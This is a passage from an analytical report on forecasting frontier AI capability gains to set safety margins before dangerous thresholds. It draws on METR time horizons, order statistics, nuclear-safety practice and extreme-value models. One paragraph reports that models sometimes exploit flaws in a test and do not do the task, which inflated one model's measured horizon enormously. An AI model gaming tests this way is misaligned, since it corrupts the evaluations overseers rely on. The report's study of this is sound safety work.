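METR's projection and Farmer and Lafond's formula account for different sources of error. Both include uncertainty about the average growth rate. METR's projection also includes the large uncertainty about the current model's ability, which the formula leaves out. But each curve in METR's projection is smooth, with no shocks after its starting point. In the formula, future shocks account for six-sevenths of the variance when six past gains are used to forecast one period ahead.

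METR therefore left out the ordinary variation from one model to the next, which is separate from any break in the trend. Its interval for the current model may have been wide enough to cover this variation, but only by coincidence. A fuller forecast would account for it by adding a random shock to every bootstrap projection.

The projection also assumed exponential growth. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data and found that growth had already passed its steepest point in June 2025. Such a curve levels off at twice its height at that point. Since GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, the fitted ceiling must have been below 5 hours. Models had already exceeded that when the paper came out in February 2026. The paper did not present its result as a firm forecast, and a second model in it put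 the turning point for reasoning ability in June 2026. Still, two curves that both looked reasonable on the same data gave very different forecasts, and a percentile calculated from one of them does not account for that difference.

Doublings also don't all represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. For AI systems, tasks that take a human 30 minutes were barely harder than tasks that take 2 minutes, whereas difficulty rose steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A growth rate that includes the easy stretch could be too high for later models. That error would make the allowance larger than necessary, which is less dangerous than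 making it too small.

### What happened by April 2026

OpenAI released several stronger models over the next few months. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, twice the figure for GPT-5.2. *AGI Progress Journal* (akimakimov, 2026) records METR's first published value for GPT-5.3-Codex. METR added GPT-5.4 to its public chart on 10 April. The table gives a preliminary value for GPT-5.4 that Smith reported in an AI-generated article on gentic.news, so it is less reliable. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol.

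| Model | Developer | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | December 2025 | About 6 hours |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI | February 2026 | 6.5 hours, before a later correction |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | March 2026 | About 5.7 hours, preliminary |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | April 2026 | No published figure |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | June 2026 | 11.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
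| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | Anthropic | April 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The projection seems to have held for OpenAI, the company it concerned. None of the three models with a figure by April reached half the limit of 13 hours 25 minutes. GPT-5.5, OpenAI's strongest model that month, had no figure, but it probably stayed below the limit too, given that GPT-5.6 Sol was still at 11.3 hours in June.

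Anthropic's models did much better. Mythos Preview passed 13 hours 25 minutes in April, so the figure would have failed as a limit for the whole industry. METR never claimed that it covered other developers. A government setting an industry-wide limit would have needed a growth rate and a starting point for the whole frontier, plus some allowance for whichever developer pulled ahead.

#### The change of scale

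The comparison is less exact than it looks in the table because METR changed its tests in between. Its January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take a human at least 8 hours from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only 5 of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest.

Some models had longer horizons on the new tests. GPT-5 went from 2 hours 17 minutes to about 3 hours, according to Lee. Scaling up the projection in the same proportion makes it 17 or 18 hours. OpenAI's models are then even further below it, but Mythos Preview, at "at least 16 hours", is no longer clearly above it. In March METR also corrected a statistical mistake, and its figure for Opus 4.6 fell to about 12 hours from the 14.5 that akimakimov had recorded in February.

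When METR made the projection, it could not be sure that its old tests would recognise a model with a horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes. METR had calculated that even a hypothetical agent matching the best result of any AI system on every task would have a measured horizon of only about 10 hours. The larger set of tasks helped only briefly. In its progress report for February 2026, METR described that set as nearly saturated, and the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours.

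How cheating is scored mattered even more. Models sometimes exploit a flaw in a test instead of doing the task, and METR normally counts this as a failure. Counting it as a success would have raised GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to about 3 hours 50 minutes, which would not have changed METR's conclusion. For GPT-5.6 Sol, eWeek reported that the same choice raised the horizon from 11.3 hours to more than 270, far outside the range METR considers reliable. A developer should choose its scoring rule before it makes a forecast, and should repeat the calculation under the other rule to see whether the result changes.

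### Forecasts that exclude a break in the trend

METR stated that its projection assumed no exceptional algorithmic breakthrough and no especially large increase in compute. The 97.5% was therefore a conditional percentile, valid only if that assumption holds. An allowance has to work whether or not the trend breaks, so a developer also needs the unconditional percentile.

The two are connected by the probability of a break, p:

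overall chance of a miss = (1 − p) × chance of a miss without a break + p × chance of a miss with a break.

Suppose an allowance covers 97.5% of gains when the trend holds, each interval has a 10% chance of a break, and half of all breaks are too large for the allowance. The chance that a gain exceeds the allowance is then 0.9 × 2.5% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 7.3%. If every break is too large, the chance is about 12.3%, and even a perfect forecast of ordinary growth would only reduce it to 10%.

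The earlier invented example, in which ordinary gains average 6 points with a standard deviation of 2 and one half-year in ten adds a 6-point jump, shows how little a stricter conditional percentile can help:

| Percentile of ordinary gains | Allowance | Chance of a miss without a jump | Overall chance of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95th | 9.3 | 5% | 13.6% |
| 97.5th | 9.9 | 2.5% | 10.8% |
| 99th | 10.7 | 1% | 8.4% |
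| 99.9th | 12.2 | 0.1% | 4.7% |

Moving from the 95th to the 99th percentile cuts the chance of an ordinary miss by four-fifths but the overall chance of a miss by less than two-fifths. To cut that overall chance to 5%, the developer needs an allowance of about 12.1 points. With that allowance, almost every remaining miss comes from a jump, so more data on ordinary growth would hardly help.

#### Estimating the chance of a break

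The 15.3-point allowance for the frontier is closer to an unconditional percentile than METR's projection is, because the six gains it is based on include the arrival of reasoning models. Farmer and Lafond did not model breaks separately, but their tests also included any that occurred in their 53 technologies, and they judged these neither large nor common enough to ruin the forecasts. For AI, this approach relies on future breaks being about as frequent and as large as the one in the record.

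The alternative is to estimate p directly, which requires judgement, and recent judgements have tended to be too low. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), a researcher who had joined METR looked back at forecasts about AI and software engineering from 14 January, which already seemed much too conservative about a month later.

A developer can estimate p better than outsiders because it knows its own training plans. When METR asked OpenAI for this kind of information, OpenAI said that the measured abilities were in line with the increase in effective compute, and that it had shared any technique known to improve results drastically. METR did not verify these statements. It hopes to work with developers to estimate the chance of a break or detect one early.

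The assumption has to concern things a developer can observe in advance. METR's earlier evaluation of GPT-5 covered only "incremental" development, defined partly as a gain no larger than the one from o3 to GPT-5. METR later recognised that this was circular. If an allowance excludes large gains by definition, no gain can prove it too small, and a developer can't tell from it when it has stopped applying. Limits on time, compute and training methods avoid this problem because a developer can check them before a training run begins.

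A conditional percentile can therefore be a sound basis for an allowance while a developer is training models of the expected size by familiar methods. It covers errors in the estimated growth rate and, if the forecast includes them, measurement error and the usual variation between models. It does not apply to a planned run that breaks one of the conditions. It also does not cover a break the developer does not expect, such as a familiar method suddenly working much better at a larger scale.

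## Setting the allowance at the largest gain yet observed

A forecast percentile depends on an assumed distribution, and six gains are too few to check the assumption. A developer can avoid assuming a distribution by setting the allowance at the largest gain in its record. The largest of the frontier's six half-year gains is 12.67 points. With a threshold of 170, this allowance puts the trigger point at 157.3, which GPT-5.4 Pro passed in March 2026. The allowance falls between the earlier figures of 7 points for average growth and 15.3 for the 95th percentile.

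The largest observed gain is easy to audit. Epoch AI scored Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130.00 and o1 at 142.67, a gain of 12.67. Nobody can dismiss a gain of that size as speculation, because it has already happened. The developer still has to fix its interval dates in advance, because half-years that start in April and October give a largest gain of only 10.13.

### The chance that the next gain is larger

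Gains are exchangeable if they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Independent draws from the same distribution are exchangeable, whatever its shape.

Take m past gains and the next one, and suppose that no two are equal. One of these m + 1 gains is the largest. If every order is equally likely, the largest is equally likely to be in any of the m + 1 positions, including the last. The next gain therefore exceeds all the past ones with probability

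1/(m + 1).

The same reasoning covers several future gains. The largest of m + k gains is among the last k with probability

k/(m + k).

With six past gains, the chance of a miss is 1 in 7 for the next half-year. The chance of at least one miss is 1 in 4 over the next two half-years and 1 in 2 over the next six.

*Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (2020) gives the general principle that the next value is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to m + 1. *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (2025) discusses a related rule, used by Hill in 1968, that gives each gap between neighbouring past values the same probability. For the frontier, the chance of a gain above 12.67 points is one in seven, but the rule does not specify how far above that the gain might be.

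A chance of 1 in 7 is high for a dangerous threshold. Reducing it to 5% requires 19 gains, or nine and a half years of half-yearly assessments, and reducing it to 1% requires 99. *Randomization Inference* (2024) gives a formula for which past gain to use. For 95% coverage, it is the kth smallest of the m past gains, where k is 0.95 × (m + 1), rounded up. With 19 gains, k is 19, which is the largest gain. With six, k is 7, but there is no seventh gain. Six gains therefore cannot support a 95% allowance without some assumption about their distribution, such as the normal shocks behind the earlier figure of 15.3 points.

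With a longer record, dropping the assumption of a normal distribution can leave the predicted range almost unchanged. *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007) predicts a twentieth number from 19 earlier ones, which range from 10 to 22. The 95% prediction is 10 to 23 whether one assumes a normal distribution or only exchangeability.

The 1 in 7 is also an average over all possible records, and the rule is least safe for a developer that has not yet seen a jump. In the earlier invented mixture of ordinary gains and occasional jumps, six half-years without a jump would typically give a largest gain of about 8.5 points. The next gain would exceed that about 19% of the time, but it would exceed 12.67 points only 3.7% of the time.

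### Wilks's limit in nuclear safety

Nuclear engineers also use the largest value in a sample, but with a stronger guarantee, named after the statistician Samuel Wilks. They simulate an accident, such as a loss of coolant, many times with randomly drawn inputs and compare the worst result with the safety limit. They want to be 95% confident that this result is at least as bad as 95% of the results the simulation could produce.

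Each run has a 95% chance of landing below the true 95th percentile. The largest of n independent runs is too low only if all of them land there, which has a probability of 0.95ⁿ. That is 5.1% for 58 runs and 4.8% for 59, so 59 runs are enough for 95% confidence. The calculation works for any continuous distribution because, as *Evaluating probabilities without model risk* (2025) proves, the share of outcomes below a sample's maximum doesn't depend on the distribution's shape.

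Nineteen runs are enough to reduce the average chance of exceeding the maximum to 5%. But the maximum of 19 runs falls below the true 95th percentile 38% of the time, and the extra 40 runs make that less likely.

*Non-Parametric Order Statistics* describes how Westinghouse, a reactor manufacturer, used the method to analyse large loss-of-coolant accidents at many operating plants. *Wilks’ formula applied to computational tools*, a paper from Sandia National Laboratories, attributes the method's popularity to its simplicity and its fit with existing regulation.

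The frontier's record has only six of the 59 gains needed. The chance that the largest of six covers 95% of gains is only about 26%. At 95% confidence, it covers at least 61% of them. With half-yearly assessments, the record would not reach 59 gains until January 2053. A developer could divide the past three years into 59 intervals of about 19 days, but the largest of those gains would only bound growth over 19 days.

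Engineers can also draw every run from the same distribution and do more runs if they need them, whereas a developer cannot rerun the last three years. Even then, Wilks's limit is imprecise. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks’ One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, tested it on a quantity whose true 95th percentile is 1.645. The limit from 59 runs was 2.313, or 41% too high. The k/(m + k) formula implies that a second batch of 59 runs has an even chance of exceeding the first batch's maximum.

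### When the guarantee fails

Gains are not exchangeable when growth accelerates. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that growth accelerated, since non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year and the frontier improved by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models arrived. The two smallest of the six gains also came first, which would have a 1 in 15 chance of happening if every order were equally likely. This is weak evidence on its own, but it agrees with Epoch AI's estimates.

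If gains rise steadily, an allowance set at the largest past gain is too small every time, though only by the latest increase. A sudden change is more dangerous. If gains follow an exponential distribution and their average doubles, the chance that the next gain exceeds the largest of six earlier ones rises from 14% to 34%.

A fat tail does not change the 1 in 7 chance of a miss, but it makes a miss much larger. The next table shows how large a new record would be if a gain exceeded 12.67 points. The normal and exponential distributions match the frontier's mean gain, and the normal also matches its standard deviation. The power law is the one used earlier, in which gains twice as large are a quarter as frequent.

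| Distribution of gains | Average new record | Size that one new record in 20 exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 14.5 | 17.8 |
| Exponential | 18.7 | 30.8 |
| Power law | 25.3 | 56.7 |

The average miss is less than 2 points under the normal distribution, but under the power law the average new record is twice the old one.

A short record may also contain no jump. If jumps occur in one half-year out of ten, 53% of records of six half-years have none. As of July 2024, the largest half-year gain on the frontier's record was 3.81 points, and the next gain was more than three times as large.

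### Fukushima Daiichi

The tsunami protection at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant relied on a short record. There were no tsunami guidelines when the plant's owner, TEPCO, obtained its permits. According to TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Analysis Report*, the company based its design on the greatest tsunami height in historical records, 3.122 metres above the local reference level. That height was measured at a port 50 kilometres away after the Chilean earthquake of 1960.

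According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, the plant's design relied on records from only the previous few hundred years. Those records showed no large earthquake directly offshore, although tsunamis had reached about 38 metres on the coast farther north. Even if the records had covered 400 years and the risk never changed, a plant that ran for 40 years would have had a 40/440, or 1 in 11, chance of meeting a wave higher than any recorded there.

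The March 2011 wave was about 13 metres high, 4.2 times the historical maximum. TEPCO had put the seawater pumps at 4 metres and the main buildings of the first four reactors at 10 metres. The flood knocked out most of the plant's power, and three reactors melted down.

Earlier evidence had pointed to larger waves. The National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) notes that a tsunami in the year 869 had flooded a comparable area of the nearby Sendai Plain. Research published in 2001 suggested that such tsunamis recurred every 800 to 1,100 years. In 2008 TEPCO ran trial calculations assuming a large earthquake closer to the plant and found that water could reach 15.7 metres on part of the site, close to the 15.5 metres the actual flood reached. TEPCO asked for further studies instead of adding protection, partly because there was no record of a magnitude-8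 earthquake off Fukushima.

One accident cannot show how often the rule fails. The same approach turned out differently at the Onagawa plant, which was closer to the earthquake. The historical record there gave a design height of 2 to 3 metres, but the owner built the plant at 14.8 metres. The wave was again about 13 metres high, and the main part of the site stayed dry.

The IAEA describes how to lengthen a short record by including data from similar places elsewhere in the world. A magnitude-9.5 earthquake had already struck Chile, on the rim of the same ocean. An AI developer can likewise include its competitors' gains. Before 2026, Anthropic's largest half-year gain on the public index was 8.93 points, and its next half-year gain was 12.51. An allowance based on its own record would have been 3.6 points too small, while one based on the frontier's largest gain, 12.67 points, would have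 been just enough.

### Multiplying the record

The usual fix is to multiply the largest gain by a factor such as 1.5. For the frontier, that gives an allowance of 19.0 points and a trigger point of 151.0, which Gemini 3 Pro passed in November 2025. If capability grows by 14 points a year, safeguards would take effect about five months earlier than they would with the largest gain alone.

Earthquake engineers have long used similar margins. According to the IAEA, common international practice in the 1960s and 1970s was to assume an earthquake larger than the largest on record, striking at the closest possible distance, to compensate for short records. The designers of Fukushima Daiichi's first reactors did not do this. Later standards multiply the earthquake level that a plant is designed for. European requirements from 1998 check a plant at 1.4 times that level, and the US regulator uses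 1.67 times.

Those factors are for earthquakes, so they don't directly support any particular factor for AI. A rule of thumb also doesn't provide a consistent level of protection. When researchers in the 1990s estimated how rare the older design earthquakes were, their estimates ranged from once in 1,000 years to once in 100,000 years.

A factor of 1.5 would have raised Fukushima Daiichi's design height to only 4.7 metres. It would also have been too small at the AI frontier in late 2024, when the developer would have needed a factor of 3.3.

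A developer can justify a factor by choosing an acceptable chance of a miss and assuming a shape for the tail. Under the power law used above, a gain is c² times less likely to exceed c times the record than to exceed the record itself, so the chance of a miss is

1/(c² × (m + 1)).

Under an exponential distribution, it is

1/(1 + c) × 2/(2 + c) × … × m/(m + c).

For six past gains, the results are surprisingly similar:

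| Factor | Chance of a miss, exponential | Chance of a miss, power law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| 1.5 | 6.8% | 6.3% |
| 2 | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| 3 | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 0.9% |

Keeping the chance of a miss to 5% requires a factor of about 1.7 under either distribution. The factor should shrink as the record grows. With 12 gains, about 1.2 is enough, and with 19 the developer needs no factor. These figures assume exchangeable gains, so they don't protect against acceleration. A developer that uses them also loses the rule's main attraction, which is that it doesn't require assuming a distribution. The extreme-value models in the next section assume a distribution explicitly and estimate its tail from the data.

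Known causes of jumps can also justify a factor. In the invented example, an ordinary gain of 6 points plus two jumps of 6 points each comes to 18, so an allowance of 19.0 would cover two jumps in an otherwise average half-year. Measurement error justifies a much smaller factor, because the top of the 90% range for the largest frontier gain, about 14 points, is only 1.1 times the estimate.

### When one gain sets the allowance for years

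The rule can also keep the allowance too large for a long time, because the largest gain never leaves the record. Gains averaged 6.6 points over the three half-years after the largest one, and an allowance of 12.67 points is almost twice that. At every threshold, the larger allowance triggers safeguards about five months earlier than an allowance of 7 points would.

If half-yearly gains are exchangeable (every ordering is equally likely), the largest of the six observed so far has a 1 in 2 chance of remaining the record for another six half-years, until July 2029, and a 1 in 4 chance of remaining the record until July 2035.

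The largest observed gain is the one most likely to contain a large upward error, so a developer should remeasure it before relying on it and correct any error they find. The developer should not exclude the gain just because it has a known cause, such as the arrival of reasoning models, because another new method could have a similar effect.

Using the second-largest gain reduces the influence of a single outlier. In nuclear analysis, this takes 93 computer runs instead of the 59 needed to get the same guarantee from the largest value. The drawback is much greater with only six gains, because the frontier's allowance would fall to 7.56 points, barely above average growth, and the chance of a miss would double to 2 in 7.

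A developer could instead keep only the last six half-years. The 12.67-point gain would drop out in January 2028. If no later gain had exceeded 7.56 points, the allowance would fall by 5.1 points at once, although the danger had not changed. The chance of a miss would also stay at 1 in 7 indefinitely, even if the gains were exchangeable. To reduce it, the developer would have to keep old gains for longer, including the outlier.

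## Extreme-value models and assumed upper limits

The largest gain on record does not indicate how much larger the next record could be. Extreme-value models estimate this by fitting a curve to the largest past gains and extending it to gains larger than any observed. A developer can instead assume a limit on the next gain, based on other evidence such as its available computing power.

### Peaks over a threshold

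The most common extreme-value method is called "peaks over a threshold". Its threshold is a statistical cut-off, not a capability threshold. An analyst chooses a high cut-off, discards every value below it and fits a distribution to the excesses, which are the amounts by which the remaining values exceed the cut-off. With a cut-off of 5 points, a gain of 12.67 has an excess of 7.67.

The method uses the generalised Pareto distribution, in which the chance that an excess is larger than z is

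(1 + ξz/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale, σ, is measured in points and sets the typical size of an excess. The shape, ξ, determines how quickly very large excesses become rare. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−z/σ), which is the exponential distribution. When ξ is positive, the distribution has a fat tail. For example, when ξ is 0.5, very large excesses follow the power law from earlier sections, in which each doubling in size divides the frequency by four. When ξ is negative, no excess can be larger than σ divided by the absolute value of ξ, so gains have an upper limit.

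Statisticians use this family because a theorem from the 1970s shows that, for a very wide range of distributions, the excesses above a high enough cut-off approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution, whatever the ordinary values look like. *Analytical Conjugate Priors for Subclasses of Generalized Pareto Distributions* (2023) states that the approximation is accurate when the cut-off removes almost all of the data and still leaves plenty above it. Six gains are too few for any cut-off to meet both conditions.

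To find the level that large gains exceed once in N times, the analyst sets the formula equal to 1/N and solves for z. The result is

cut-off + (σ/ξ) × (N^ξ − 1),

or cut-off + σ × ln N when the shape is zero. N counts only the gains above the cut-off. If half of all gains are above it, the level that gains exceed once in 20 intervals is the level that large gains exceed once in 10.

### How much the shape matters

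The next table shows excesses for a scale of 3 points. The developer would add each figure to the cut-off.

| Shape | Half of excesses are larger than | 1 in 20 is larger than | 1 in 100 is larger than |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 1.9 | 6.3 | 8.2 |
| 0 | 2.1 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| 0.25 | 2.3 | 13.4 | 25.9 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 20.8 | 54.0 |

Raising the shape parameter from 0 to 0.5 adds less than half a point to the median excess but more than doubles the 1-in-20 level and nearly quadruples the 1-in-100 level.

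The table exaggerates the problem somewhat, because an analyst who changes the shape will also refit the scale to the same data. If both curves have a mean of 3 points, the curve with a shape of 0.5 needs a scale of 1.5, and its 1-in-20 level is 10.4 points instead of 20.8. If they have the same median instead, its 1-in-20 level is 17.4. Refitting leaves a larger gap between the curves at rarer levels. With equal means, the 1-in-100 level is 27 points at a shape of 0.5 and 13.8 at a shape of 0.

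#### Why a dozen gains cannot settle it

The two shapes differ mainly in how often they produce very large gains, and a short record will probably contain none. If the mean excess is 3 points, the chance that a dozen large gains include no excess above 9 points is 54% with a shape of 0 and 46% with a shape of 0.5. An analyst therefore learns almost nothing about the shape from whether such an excess appears.

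The usual fitting method chooses the scale and shape that make the observed data most probable. For long records, the standard error of the shape estimate is about (1 + ξ)/√n, where ξ is the true shape and n is the number of large gains. With a true shape of 0.5 and 12 large gains, this formula gives a standard error of 0.43, so 95% of estimates will fall between about −0.35 and 1.35. A shape of −0.35 implies a firm upper limit on gains, while a shape of 1.35 implies a tail so fat that the average excess is infinite.

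By the same formula, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would need about 34 large gains to have an 80% chance of telling 0.5 from 0. If one half-year in two brings a large gain, collecting that many takes 34 years. *Flexible Extreme Value Inference And Hill Plots* (2015) reaches a similar number by a different method, saying that one should not expect to find a power-law tail in fewer than about 30 observations unless the data follow a power law exactly.

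Weather and climate researchers have had the same difficulty with much longer records. *Extreme Value Statistics of the Total Energy in an Intermediate Complexity Model* fitted a related distribution to the highest total energy in each year of a simulated atmosphere, which can produce as many years of data as a researcher wants. With 1,000 yearly maxima, the uncertainty in the shape was at most 21% of the estimate, and with 300 it was 45%. With 50 it reached 600%, and the fitted curve wrongly implied that the energy had no upper limit. *Wireless Channel Modeling Based on Extreme Value Theory for Ultra-Reliable Communications* (2020) warns of the opposite error, in which a fit to only a few extreme events can produce a very short tail with a definite end.

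Lowering the cut-off adds data, but the added gains are ordinary ones and carry little information about the tail. *Characterization of the frequency of extreme events by the Generalized Pareto Distribution* reports a standard error for the shape parameter of 0.036 when all 4,985 events are fitted and 0.156 when only the extreme events are. The paper advises against trusting the smaller figure, because small and medium events dominate that fit. With the extreme events alone, the estimated chance of a very large event differed by a factor of 14 between the two ends of the 90% range for the shape parameter.

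#### The frontier's three large gains

Three of the frontier's six half-year gains were above 5 points. They exceeded it by 7.67, 2.56 and 2.41 points, an average of 4.21. With a shape parameter of 0, the gain expected to be exceeded once in 20 half-years is 5 + 4.21 × ln 10, or 14.7 points. With a shape parameter of 0.5 and the same mean excess, it is 14.1 points. Both are close to the 15.3 points calculated by assuming normal shocks.

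The two shapes agree mostly because their curves happen to cross near that level. For the level that gains exceed once in 200 half-years, they give 24.4 and 42.9 points. Raising the cut-off from 5 points to 7 leaves the same three gains above it but lowers the once-in-20 level from 14.7 to 12.1. Three excesses are also too few to estimate the scale precisely. Even if the developer knew that the shape was exactly 0, the 90% range would be 2.0 to 15.5 points for the scale and 9.6 to 41 for the once-in-20 level.

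Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, proposes the generalised Pareto distribution for sudden AI jumps on theoretical grounds. Perrier models an AI system that tips into a catastrophic state when a parameter such as training compute passes a critical value, and argues that the resulting damage has a fat tail. The paper has no data and gets the fat tail by assuming that damage follows a power law near the critical value. The derivation also requires one quantity to shrink to zero as damage grows, but in the resulting formula that quantity increases. The paper gives a developer no reason to prefer one tail shape over another.

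### Where extrapolation has worked

Extreme-value methods can work well on AI systems when data are plentiful. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) addresses a problem that testers at Anthropic face before every release. A test might use a thousand queries, but users will send billions, so a behaviour too rare to appear in testing may still appear in use.

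They measured how likely each test query was to produce a harmful output, even if it never did so in practice. Most of these probabilities were tiny, but the highest ones rose in a regular way as the number of queries increased. In a simplified example with invented numbers, the most dangerous 1% of queries each have at least a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance of producing a harmful output, and the most dangerous 0.1% have at least a one-in-10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. Ignoring the minus sign, the exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking to two-thirds of its value with every tenfold increase in queries, it will be 2.67 and then 1.78. The worst query in 100,000 would then produce a harmful output about once in 60 attempts.

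The actual method fits a straight line to the ten highest scores on a transformed scale, which is equivalent to assuming a shape of zero on that scale. The team tested it on instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all sample sizes, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The average error was still a factor of about 50, because some forecasts were much further off.

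An allowance needs a much shorter extrapolation. Going from six half-years to a once-in-20 level is roughly a threefold step, whereas Jones and colleagues went a hundred times beyond their sample. But their success depended on conditions that model generations do not meet:

- They had hundreds of queries to choose the ten highest from. The frontier has six half-year gains altogether.
- They drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source, and did not study what happens when the source changes. Successive models often come from different training methods.
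- They could split 100,000 queries into many separate trials and count how often the forecast failed. A developer has only one record of gains.
- A probability cannot be higher than 1, which limits how wrong a forecast can be. A gain has no such ceiling.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues needed even fewer samples in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They made unsafe versions of a model that often produce harmful outputs, then corrected mathematically for the difference. This let them estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. The nearest equivalent for gains would be to train many small models with varied methods and record how much each improved. That would supply a large sample, but a developer would still not know whether gains in its largest models have the same tail.

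### Steady drift plus rare jumps

With so few gains, a simple model of how jumps occur may be more useful than a fitted tail. In this model, capability rises at a steady rate of μ points a year, and jumps arrive at random at an average rate of λ a year. The gain over t years is μt plus the size of any jumps in that time, and the chance of at least one jump is

1 − e^(−λt).

At one jump every four years, λ is 0.25. The chance of a jump is then 6% in a quarter, 12% in a half-year and 22% in a year.

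Under this model, an allowance set at a percentile of gains per interval can fail to account for jumps. Suppose a developer tests every quarter and sets the allowance at the 90th percentile of quarterly gains. Since 94% of quarters have no jump, the 90th percentile is a quarter without one, and the allowance equals the quarter's drift however large the jumps are. The next table uses a drift of 14 points a year and jumps of 6 points, which is about how far Claude Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's earlier trend. It leaves out ordinary variation between intervals.

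| Interval | Chance of a jump | Allowance at the 90th percentile per interval | Chance of a miss within a year | Allowance that keeps the yearly chance below 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month | 2% | 1.2 | 22% | 7.2 |
| Quarter | 6% | 3.5 | 22% | 9.5 |
| Half-year | 12% | 13.0 | 1.4% | 13.0 |
| Year | 22% | 20.0 | 2.6% | 20.0 |

If this developer moves from half-yearly to quarterly tests, its allowance falls from 13.0 to 3.5 points, and the chance of a miss within a year rises from 1.4% to 22%. The extra testing would make the developer less safe, even though the size and frequency of jumps haven't changed.

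The developer can avoid this by fixing the acceptable probability per year and calculating the percentile from that. A 10% chance per year corresponds to 2.6% per quarter, so the quarterly allowance has to be at the 97.4th percentile. For monthly tests it is the 99.1st, and both percentiles are high enough to include a jump.

The last column of the table also shows that testing monthly instead of yearly removes almost 13 points of drift from the allowance, but the allowance can never fall below the 6 points for a single jump. Frequent tests also help the developer discover a jump sooner, a benefit the table leaves out. If jumps come at random times, the average delay before the next test is three months with half-yearly tests and two weeks with monthly ones.

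#### Jumps of different sizes

Real jumps vary in size, so the generalised Pareto distribution is useful again here. If a developer accepts a yearly chance q of a jump too large for its allowance, the allowance has to cover all but the largest 1 in N jumps, where N = λ/q. At one jump every four years and an accepted chance of 1% a year, N is 25. For jumps that average 6 points, the next table gives the required half-yearly allowance, which is 7 points of drift plus the 1-in-N jump.

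| Accepted chance per year | N | Allowance, shape 0 | Allowance, shape 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 | 26.3 | 31.0 |
| 0.1% | 250 | 40.1 | 95.9 |

With a threshold of 170, the smallest of these allowances puts the trigger point at 143.7, which o3 passed in April 2025. The largest puts it at 74.1, more than 50 points below GPT-4. The data cannot determine the shape. At a yearly chance of 1%, the choice of shape changes the allowance by less than 5 points, but at 0.1% it determines whether the allowance is usable.

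The rate of jumps is nearly as uncertain. The frontier's record has one clear jump in three years, so a 90% interval for the underlying rate runs from about one jump in 58 years to 1.6 a year. A developer that recalculates the rate just after a jump will also tend to overestimate it, because the developer has chosen to end the record at an unusual moment. *Inference for extreme values under threshold-based stopping rules* (2019) examines this problem for records that end when a value passes a set level. One remedy is to leave out the final year, but that makes the estimate of the shape less precise. A developer with three years of data and one jump could also lose its only jump this way.

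### Limits from compute and known methods

People who want the allowance to cover the "largest plausible gain" are assuming that gains have an upper limit, even if they do not use statistics. In the generalised Pareto distribution, such a limit corresponds to a negative shape parameter. The developer cannot tell from past gains whether the limit exists, let alone where it is, and has to derive it from other information.

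Compute has the most concrete upper limit, because a developer knows how many chips it has and how long it can run them. Suppose its next model could use at most ten times as much compute as its last. At the earlier invented rate of 6 points for each fourfold increase in effective compute, the extra compute would add 10.0 points.

Better algorithms also raise effective compute, but by a much less certain amount. If they raise it sixfold a year, which is Ho and colleagues' central estimate, the half-year gain rises from 10.0 points to 13.8. At their highest estimate, fiftyfold a year, it rises to 18.4. Even the fiftyfold rate is not a true limit, because it describes past progress and a new discovery could add more. The rate of 6 points per fourfold increase is also an average. A developer can therefore put a firm limit on one input but can only roughly estimate the resulting capability.

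Even a rough guide can rule out the most extreme results of a fat-tailed model. The allowance of 95.9 points has to cover a jump of about 89 points. At 6 points per fourfold increase in effective compute, that jump would take around 800 million times as much effective compute. If the developer can increase raw compute only tenfold, better algorithms would have to supply the remaining factor of 80 million. Nobody has proved that impossible, but the size of the improvement required is a much better reason to doubt such a jump than anything in six half-year gains.

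Shah and colleagues use their assumption of approximate continuity similarly, to conclude that safety measures need only handle capabilities that could plausibly arise over the "next several scales". Since the assumption concerns inputs and not calendar time, an allowance based on it should cover a stated increase in compute and research effort. The developer should test again when it reaches that increase, however soon that is.

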